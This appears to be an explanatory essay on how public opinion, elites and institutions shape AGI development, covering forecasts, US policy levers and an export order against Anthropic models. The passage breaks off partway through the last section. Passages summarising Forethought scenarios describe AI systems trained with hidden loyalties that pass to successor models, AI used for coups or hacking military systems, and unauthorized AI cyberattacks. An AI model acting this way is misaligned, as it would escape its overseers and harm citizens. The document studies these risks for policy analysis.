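# Public opinion, elite influence and political power in the development of AGI

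## Who can influence AGI development, and through what institutions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A small number of companies, most of them American, are trying to build one. Governments can speed up that work, slow it, steer it or forbid parts of it, and voters, donors, company heads and scientists all try to influence what governments do. How far each succeeds depends a good deal on institutions, which determine who can act alone, who needs the agreement of others, and whose support officials need to stay in office.

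### What counts as AGI, and how near it looks

Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI models with tests adapted from those psychologists give people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. An autonomous system that outperformed humans at most paid work but stored no lasting memories would be AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under the paper's.

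*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes testing systems on ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, and comparing the results with those of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that scored above the median on all ten would match at least half of those adults in each faculty. But according to the paper, existing tests are too patchy to give a reliable answer, especially for attention, learning and social cognition. A law that took effect "when AGI arrives" would therefore have to specify who measures it and how. OpenAI itself now puts less emphasis on the term, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that give more space to the problems of present-day AI.

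Politicians have begun to treat AGI as near, and recent measurements help to explain why. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task AI models can complete, based on the time a person would need for it. It published its latest update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The models do worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026).

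AI also seems to be speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's range of uncertainty, 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

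Unauthorized cyberattacks by AI systems have added to the alarm in Washington. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) permanently and calls AI development a national emergency. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rarely agrees with Sanders, but he hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

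### The developers and what politics can change

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a widely cited index of model performance, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI compete with both. All five companies are American or have American owners, which is the main reason American politics matters so much to AGI development. They train and run their models in data centers, where many of the chips come from Nvidia, another American company.

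The trajectory of AGI covers how fast companies develop it, which company or country leads, what safety conditions developers must meet, and who gains from the result. Goals in these areas can conflict. In its Charter, OpenAI worried about a race late in AGI development that would leave no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead, but it also said it had to stay at the cutting edge. On who gains, OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* includes a commitment to prevent power from concentrating among a few companies, governments or individuals. Governments also have to weigh safety against leadership, since a rule that slows American developers may allow more time for safety work but also shrink their lead over Chinese developers.

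### The public, elites and political power

Public opinion is the spread of views across a population, which researchers usually estimate with surveys. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. A legislator can safely ignore a large majority that votes on other issues, but it is riskier to ignore a small group that votes only on this one. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, which shows their position but not its salience. An exit poll on the midterm elections came closer to measuring salience. In that poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centers, and a voter angry about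 electricity bills may have no view on AGI.

Elites are people whose office, wealth, company or expertise gives them unusual influence over policy. They do not all want the same policies. President Donald Trump, for example, has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry, while some Republicans in Congress have joined Democrats in proposing to slow it down.

People with money or companies also disagree about whether to slow AI development. In the autumn of 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on all frontier developers to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, did not, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Commercial interest could help explain either position. Nvidia sells more chips when developers train more models, and a slowdown that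 everyone observes may suit companies already ahead.

Experts disagree about the basic facts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts built on METR's measurements greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google, whose staff use AI for much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply it can handle. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so the two sides are partly looking at different companies. An officeholder can therefore find expert support for either haste or caution.

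These groups overlap, since company heads may be experts and officeholders may be rich. But officeholders also have formal political power, which is the ability to decide what government does, block a decision, or choose which questions government decides. The last of these abilities gets too little attention. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI, and they fear that the public may miss its chance to shape the answer. Sanders's bill would have Congress decide a version of that question, but only if those who control the agenda schedule a vote.

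Control of the agenda can matter because whoever chairs the committee responsible for AI can hold hearings on one bill and ignore another. Senators have disagreed about whether to move that responsibility to a new committee. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee to bring the Senate's work on AI together. Cruz said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, a Democrat about to chair one of them, wanted to see the specifics first.

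### How influence reaches a developer

The public and elites usually influence AGI indirectly, by pressing officeholders with votes, money, access or advice. Officeholders then use policy levers, which are measures a government can take to speed, slow, direct or stop AI development. These change what developers may do, or what it costs them, and the developers' choices then affect the outcome.

Nvidia's effort to sell H200 chips to China shows that elites can win a policy decision without getting the result they wanted, at least for months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months for permission to make the sales, and in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to allow them to approved customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records in which the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD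 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

It is also hard to know how much difference the lobbying made, because Trump may have wanted the sales for his own reasons. Political scientists face the same difficulty when they study whole populations. They call policy responsive to a group only when it moves towards what the group wants because the group wants it. A law that most voters like is weak evidence of responsiveness to voters if wealthy donors or the president also wanted it.

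Company heads and politicians also try to change public opinion, though an accident or a cyberattack can change it faster than they can. Developers can also make choices that no government has required, as Amodei asked them to do.

### American institutions

A US president can act alone by executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. Orders are quick to issue but easy for a later president to rescind. Joe Biden signed one on AI oversight in 2023, and Donald Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office in January 2025. A president can also persuade companies to cooperate. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety audits.

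Agencies write rules under powers that Congress has given them, and these rules bind companies directly. Making a rule usually takes longer than signing an order, and companies can challenge it in court. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim export control rule aimed at Chinese developers that rent computing power on restricted chips through data centers in other countries. Export controls are legal limits on sending goods or software to foreign countries or foreign nationals, or giving them access to either.

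A statute is a law that Congress passes. It lasts until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down, so a later president cannot cancel it alone, but it is hard to pass. Both chambers must pass the same text, and most bills need 60 of 100 votes to proceed in the Senate because of the filibuster. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

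In the Congress that meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats, by the count of Lau and colleagues. They are planning many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Even if all Democrats vote together, they will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they will need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Some subjects can attract that much support. In November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals, among other things, with the energy costs of data centers. Legislators also attach proposals to bills that Congress is very likely to pass. For example, House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

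States also make laws, but Congress can override them through preemption. A federal "floor" sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws in place, while a "ceiling" overrides those too. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has been reworking a frontier AI bill into a floor that would override only less stringent state laws. For a developer, this difference may matter more than anything else in the bill, because under a ceiling a weak federal law could replace a stricter one in California or New York.

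Elections decide who holds these offices, often before the general election in November. Where one party nearly always wins, the deciding contest is its primary, in which voters choose the party's candidate. Few people vote in most primaries, so a motivated group or a large sum of money can have more influence there. Much of the money comes from super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. A super PAC can affect how a legislator votes without spending anything, if the legislator expects it to spend in support of an opponent.

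### Where other countries differ

In a parliamentary system the government normally depends on the support of a majority in the legislature, so the split between president and Congress has no real counterpart. A British prime minister with a solid majority in the House of Commons can pass most laws. The House of Lords can usually only delay them, and in practice the monarch does not refuse assent. The most likely obstacle is a revolt within the governing party, so its own members of parliament have more influence than the opposition. Where parties govern in coalition, as they usually do in Germany, a junior partner can block a bill. A parliament might regulate AI much faster than Congress could, but it would have less power over developers whose headquarters and largest data centers are in the United States.

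In China's one-party state, the Communist Party leadership sets the direction, ministries and provincial governments work out the details, and the national legislature approves what the leadership puts before it. Citizens cannot vote the party out, but officials watch for public anger and sometimes give way to it. Companies, scientists and ministries compete for the leadership's attention, mostly in private. Fewer people need to agree on a decision to speed up or restrain AI in China than in the United States, and outsiders find it harder to learn who influenced the decision.

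## Why it may matter who holds political power when AGI is built

Whoever governs the United States while companies are building AGI may have more influence over how it turns out than anyone who governs before or after. The argument for this has four premises. AGI depends on so few companies and chip suppliers that a handful of states could control it. The choices that matter most may fall within a few years. The people who might hold office in those years have real freedom to choose, and they would choose differently from one another. Some of their choices will be hard to undo. For anyone who rejects one of these premises, AGI is a much weaker reason to care who wins an election.

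### What is at stake in one election

A simple formula combines the premises:

effect of a change of officeholder = p × d × b

Here p is the probability that the decisive choices fall within the officeholder's term, d is the difference between the outcomes of the rivals' policies, and b is the probability that the winner's policy takes effect and lasts.

As an invented example, suppose outcomes run from 0 points (the worst) to 100 (the best), and the rivals' policies would lead to outcomes 20 points apart. If p is 0.3 and b is 0.5, the effect is 0.3 × 20 × 0.5 = 3 points. Doubling any one factor doubles the effect, so the factor with the widest range of plausible values can change it most. The table varies one factor at a time, over ranges that are also invented, and keeps the other two at their original values.

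| Factor varied | Invented range | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 6 |
| d | 10 to 30 points | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| b | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.8 to 4.2 |

With these numbers, p matters most, and forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. But someone who thinks every plausible president would race to build AGI might set d at 1 point. The effect would then be 0.15 points, and only 0.3 points even if p were 0.6.

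The factors also affect one another. Very fast progress makes it more likely that the decisive choices fall in the current term, but it leaves officials less time to act, which lowers b. A president who slows development pushes some of the choices into a successor's term. The formula measures only how much is at stake, so two people can agree on all three numbers and still support opposite candidates.

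### When the decisive choices may fall

President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the next two presidential terms end in January 2033 and January 2037. Published forecasts of when AGI will be built range from the current term to the middle of the century.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gives the earliest dates. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In early 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from nearly 2,000 contributors, gave later dates, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, which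 surveys a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, gave the latest date of the three. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) compares the institute's forecast and definition of AGI with those of other groups.

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability | US presidential term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Ends January 2029 |
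| Metaculus, early 2026 (TechBullion) | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | About a quarter by the end of this term, another quarter in the next |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 (Lee) | AI beats an expert in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person | Median 2050 | Ends January 2053 |

These forecasts concern different events, so averaging them would make little sense. A median alone also does not show how likely AGI is by an earlier date. Metaculus's median is 2033, but its forecast gives only a roughly 25% chance that AGI will arrive in the term that ends that January, about the same as in the years before that term. A median of 2050 is compatible with a substantial chance of AGI by 2033. Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which makes the prediction hard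 to check a year later.

Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecast dates have also assumed that AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible, with nobody deliberately slowing it down. If there is a real chance that governments or companies will hold development back, the project's probabilities are too high to use directly as p.

The group's forecasts have changed quickly. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is a system good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August his colleague Brendan Halstead gave that milestone a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. By November both expected the superhuman researcher, a much harder milestone, to arrive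 in 2027.

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI progress has been 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. These estimates rely heavily on evidence from one company, and according to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

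AGI may also arrive without changing much for a while. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organization Forethought, includes a scenario in which bottlenecks hold back AI progress, competitors soon catch up, and governments cope easily with the slow real-world effects. The Indian Express reports that METR did not see significant bottlenecks to further progress at Anthropic. But METR was looking at AI research, and a hospital or a ministry may need years to adopt what a laboratory can build.

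Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to doubt a median forecast of 2050, though accuracy over 18 months is weaker evidence about a date decades away.

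Officials may make some of the decisive choices about AGI before it is built. By the time an AI system can do most intellectual work, they may already have settled which countries can buy the chips, what safety tests developers must pass, and who controls the leading project. So the chance that decisive choices are made during the current US presidential term may be higher than the chance that AGI arrives before the term ends in January 2029.

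If the AI Futures dates are right, however, Trump is the most important president for AGI, and the 2028 election will come too late to change that. Voters have just replaced the majority in Congress. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that Democrats can now use investigations, spending negotiations and votes on nominees against the administration. On the Metaculus dates, the winner in 2028 is about as likely as Trump to be in office when AGI arrives.

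### Whether leaders have a choice

Competition with China could force any president to race to build AGI, whatever they promised as a candidate. A country that slows down alone may lose its lead, and with it much of its influence over how AGI is built.

How much room a president has to pause AI development depends partly on how far the United States is ahead of China. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones. It also thought it would have heard by then if the Communist Party had merged China's AI projects into one. A seven-month lead might allow a pause of a few months, but probably not one of several years unless China agreed to pause too.

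Racing may also backfire. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, partly because victory could destroy what the winner wanted to protect. Whoever controlled the system would have so much power that liberal democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, so an American sprint could speed up China's progress. Neither argument proves that presidents will hold back, but if it is debatable whether racing is wise, two presidents can reach different conclusions.

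Competition between companies gives political leaders more to decide, if anything. A company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, but a government can prevent this by requiring them all to slow down. Trump disagreed with Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express. A president who agreed might have made it mandatory, or at least tried to.

Policies could still converge for domestic reasons, and in some areas they already have. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gives bipartisan measures such as chip export controls and online protection for children the best chance of becoming law. A change of president may matter little for these measures. The parties differ more clearly over binding safety rules, which the Trump administration has opposed. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable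 standards and independent audits before a model's release. But Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability, and parties often promise more than they deliver, so what leaders have done in office is better evidence of d than what they say they would do.

Political support for building AGI at all may also be less secure than it looks. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht warned that technology leaders had tied their cause closely to one party and would suffer when that party lost. He thought a backlash could come through midterm elections, state laws or a Democratic victory in 2028. An accident could turn opinion against AGI even faster. Growth in American nuclear power stalled after the Three Mile Island accident, despite the technology's military and commercial value. A war with China could divert money, energy and official attention from AGI to immediate military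 needs.

Leicht also expects resistance from people whose jobs AI threatens. American dockworkers blocked port automation, and he thinks white-collar workers would be richer, more numerous and more visible opponents. Fear of change could spread well beyond those who lose their jobs, and politicians looking for a new cause could take it up.

The midterms support part of this. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures, but that the election will determine what happens to AI. That is close to what Leicht feared, since an industry allied with one party can lose influence in an election mostly about other issues. The stakes of any one election remain uncertain. If no settled consensus binds the next president, d is larger, but a later majority may reverse whatever that president does, which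 lowers b.

### Whether governments can act in time

Governments can control AGI development much more easily if only a few organizations are able to build AGI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that five companies control the leading AI models, and attributes this to the computing power that frontier development requires. The chips that provide this power come from an even narrower supply chain. Nvidia designs many of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A few governments can therefore influence every frontier developer, directly or through its suppliers.

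In November 2026 Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to computing power abroad, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The same digest cites a Bloomberg report that some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, which were not approved for export to China, had been found in at least two Chinese data centers. Washington can evidently make the most important chip company give up sales in whole countries, but it has more trouble keeping every chip away from a determined buyer.

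Some critics doubt that democracies can control large companies at all. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls the hope that democracies will keep the power of AI companies in check "simply delusional". It argues that the failure doesn't depend on who is in office, because democratic states have always combined voting rights with economic inequality, and holding private wealth to account was never part of how they work. Nvidia's lost sales are some evidence against the strong version of this claim, but Washington restricted those sales for national security reasons. The objection is stronger where voters want a share of the gains or a say in what companies build, and no security agency wants the same thing.

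A more common objection is that governments move too slowly. Bills in the new Congress face the filibuster and a presidential veto, and National Law Review expects that many of them may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, which is after the date Lifland and colleagues give for a superhuman AI researcher. The executive branch can act sooner. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the administration built its current AI policy without new legislation and keeps all of it despite the election. Congress can "investigate, fund, delay, and decline", but it probably cannot replace that policy without the president's signature. The objection therefore applies much more to legislators than to presidents, which is a reason to give a change of president a higher b than a change of congressional majority.

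Officials can respond quickly only to developments they know about. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and Anthropic had finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers what could happen if a company keeps its best systems for internal use. The company might acquire abilities in intelligence analysis and cyberattack that traditionally belonged to states, without the checks that democracies place on their own agencies. Officials who learned of new systems only on release would be months behind and might face a company with more capable AI than the government has.

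### How AI could make a term's decisions last

Four years of mistaken AI policy could do lasting damage. Later governments can often undo their predecessors' mistakes by rescinding orders or amending laws, but they cannot recall chips that are already in another country, or delete a model that a company has published or a foreign government has stolen.

More seriously, AI could help the people in power stay there. Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy running. These people can refuse, which limits even dictators. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace all three groups with systems loyal to one person or a small group.

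One of its scenarios begins during a crisis with a rival power. Military officials rush to buy robots that can replace human soldiers, and the head of state wants the robots to obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused. In another scenario, a company's chief executive has AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which pass it on to their successors, and eventually some of them end up in military equipment. A few people with sole access to the best AI could also use it to plan a takeover or break into the armed forces' computers.

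Strikes and civil disobedience would become less effective for the same reason. They work because the economy and the state stop when enough people stay at home. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that labor is valuable partly because nobody can take it away from people, even by locking them up. If AI can do the work, a ruler no longer has to bargain with people for their labor.

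Elections could continue but matter less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) compares this future to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue rather than its citizens' taxes. Such governments tend to respond less to citizens' needs. A state that relied on AI for administration, security and justice might likewise have less reason to make concessions to voters, and might be able to predict and prevent their protests.

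Hadshar described how this might look in the United States. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete over who will hand out the most, and people are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Nobody cancels an election or stages a coup in this story, so it would be hard to identify a moment when people should have resisted.

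These arguments depend on AI far beyond today's systems, and the scenarios with loyal soldiers and officials also require governments to put such AI into key institutions. Partial automation would leave many people able to refuse. Forethought acknowledges both conditions. It also expects considerable pressure on developers to make AI obey the law, and it thinks precautions could make the danger very low if work on them began early. For example, governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, and auditors could search models for secret loyalties. In a chapter of *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yardımcı similarly treats the risks to democracy as serious but avoidable through regulation, fact checking and human oversight.

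*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the stricter objection that a concentration of power does not by itself show that people will lose power permanently. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why courts, elections, rival states and other means of correction would all fail.

Qureshi pointed out to Hadshar that the Nazi and Soviet regimes both fell in the end. Hadshar replied that rivals played a large part in this, since foreign armies conquered Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that had different systems. A single power that dominated the world would face no such pressure. Several powers might also divide the world between them and have AI enforce the deal indefinitely, although she was not sure this would be technically possible.

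Nearly everyone would lose from such an outcome, so they have a strong reason to prevent it. Hadshar thinks they might still fail to coordinate, because confusion about what is happening could hide the danger until it is too late. But she also thinks AI could help many people organize quickly, and that the majority might end up with more power than before. Some proposed remedies move the risk elsewhere. Audits for secret loyalties make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but they could also stop a company from disabling systems that a government was abusing.

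So far the case for permanence rests on plausible mechanisms, and no country has replaced its army or civil service with AI. The possibility of permanence adds little to b for ordinary policies. It matters most when a leader wants to stay in power, or carelessly builds a system that someone else could use to do so. An outcome that lasts for generations also makes d much larger, so even a small probability of permanence can matter a lot to the argument.

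### The first AGI project as a world government

In the most extreme case, whoever controlled the first AGI would end up governing the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how this could happen if developers learn to make AGI reliably do what they intend. The project that builds the first AGI would have to decide what principles the system follows and who can change them, and the most obvious choice for the final say would be the project's governing board. If that AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers and stop anyone else from catching up. Nobody could then force the project to give power back, though it could choose to.

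How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how little the project needs from outsiders. If progress soon hit bottlenecks, rivals would have time to catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that countries and companies could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance if they were the first to exploit new sources of power.

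Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government. The company's own government has far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once the danger is clear. A project led by one government would have no such authority above it. Other countries might restrain it by threatening war or withholding components needed to make chips, and might get access to the AI in return. But if a company in the United States succeeds, the president of the day will probably take control.

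For that reason the note gives some support to a project that several democratic governments run together from the start. Members would have fixed shares of the vote, because otherwise a country might use AGI to increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and outvote the others. The arrangement would expire after some years so that governments could negotiate a better one, and countries outside it would receive benefits and assurances about their sovereignty. Forethought says it holds these conclusions weakly and does not claim they are right all things considered.

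They are also in tension with Forethought's own work on coups, which advises governments to avoid a single centralized project unless they need one to reduce other risks. When there is only one project, whoever captures it faces no rival of equal power. Shared control is meant to solve this, since the other members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. But it would require the United States to give up power it might otherwise keep. And a president who seized a leading company in an emergency would probably act hastily and without partners, so governments that wanted to share control would have to negotiate the terms beforehand.

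## What a government can do to AI developers

Seizing a leading AI company would be extreme, and the US government has many milder options. It can stop exports, cancel contracts, test models, sue, or complain to a chief executive by phone. Some of these measures take years and need approval from Congress or a judge, while others can be done within hours. In 2026 the Trump administration used two of the fastest in disputes with Anthropic.

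### Measures the executive branch can take alone

The Commerce Department can require companies to get a license before they send chips, software or technical information abroad. Congress has exempted these decisions from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and has barred most ordinary lawsuits against them. A company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers. Commerce can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without issuing a rule. It can relax a control just as quickly, as it did for Nvidia's H200 chips.

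Controls on chips take a long time to have an effect. A foreign developer that cannot buy new chips can keep training on those it has, or rent computing power in another country. Controls on access to a model can work within hours, because the developer usually runs the model on servers it can switch off. Access controls are nearly useless once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

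Agencies also have power as customers. An agency can usually choose its AI supplier freely, and end a contract early if it pays for the work already done. A developer dropped by one agency loses only its sales to that agency. The threat is much larger if the government also forbids its contractors to deal with the developer, because those contractors include many of the country's biggest companies.

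Testing before release is still voluntary at the federal level. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reports that Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 under which the government would vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. A developer that refuses breaks no law, though it may worry about what else the government could do to it. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to make testing compulsory.

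Informal pressure is easy for officials to apply. They can summon a chief executive, criticize a company in public or ask for a promise, as Trump did with the voluntary accord of September 2026. Courts have trouble restraining such pressure because there may be no order to overturn. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats to make others punish speech the officials dislike, but a company has to prove the threat, and suing may worsen its relations with the government.

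### Measures that need Congress, a court or other governments

Only Congress can create lasting duties for developers across the whole country. It can also change who pays when AI causes harm. Lawsuits often come years after the damage, but a company that expects to pay has a reason to take precautions earlier. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, says this incentive is incomplete because an employer is liable for harm its employees cause in pursuing its business, but not for the same harm caused by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. Cato thinks current law probably cannot deal with harm from agents that a company uses only internally, such as those in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. It suggests settling how liability law applies to agents, and mentions a legal duty of care for AI development as another option.

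The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce competition law, but their cases are slow. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025. Consumer-protection cases can end sooner, sometimes with the deletion of a model. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo-storage company, agreed to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos after the FTC accused it of misleading those users. State attorneys general can also bring competition and consumer-protection cases, so a friendly administration in Washington doesn't protect a company completely.

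A data center needs land, electricity and usually several permits, and local, state and federal authorities each control some of these. Many of these authorities can delay a project, but few can approve one alone. A president can offer federal land or faster federal reviews. Policy changes mainly affect future data centers rather than those already running.

Congress decides each year how much to spend on research, and agencies choose most of the recipients. Frontier developers raise their money privately, so withholding grants would barely slow them. Grants matter more for things that companies have less reason to pay for, such as independent safety research or computing power for universities.

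Of the measures in this section, only international agreements could restrain Chinese developers with their own government's consent. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, while a president can sign a less formal agreement alone. Either may take years to negotiate. In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending nuclear tests, and the treaty they signed in 1963 still allowed tests underground. A later president can usually withdraw from an agreement. When Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court threw out their case in 1979.

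The table compares these levers in the United States. Each time is a rough estimate of how long a lever takes to affect developers after the decision to use it.

| Lever | Who can use it | How fast it works | What can stop it | How easily a successor can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Commerce Department | Weeks for sellers, months or years for foreign developers | A new law; courts on narrow grounds | Easily, but chips already sold stay abroad |
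| Export controls on model access | Commerce Department | Hours | A new law; courts on narrow grounds | Easily |
| Government purchasing | Each agency, or the president for all of them | Days to months | Courts; Congress, through spending laws | Easily, though changing systems takes months |
| Testing before release | President if voluntary, Congress if compulsory | Weeks if voluntary, years if compulsory | A developer's refusal if voluntary; courts if compulsory | Easily if it rests on an order, with difficulty if on a statute |
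| Statutes and liability | Congress and the president; states for their own law | Months to years | Filibuster, veto, courts | With difficulty, since repeal needs another law |
| Antitrust and consumer enforcement | Justice Department, FTC, state attorneys general | Months to years | Judges | Easily for a pending case, less so after a judgment |
| Permits and energy | Local, state and federal authorities | Months to years | Lawsuits; other authorities | Easily for new projects, hardly at all for finished ones |
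| Research money | Congress and agencies | One to several years | Congress; courts, if agencies withhold approved money | Easily, in a later budget |
| International agreements | President, with the Senate for treaties | Years | The Senate; other governments | Leaving is usually easy, rebuilding is hard |
| Informal pressure | Any official | Hours to weeks | Courts, if it amounts to coercion | At once |

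### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only a limited group of users had access to it. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, because export law can treat giving them access to controlled technology as an export.

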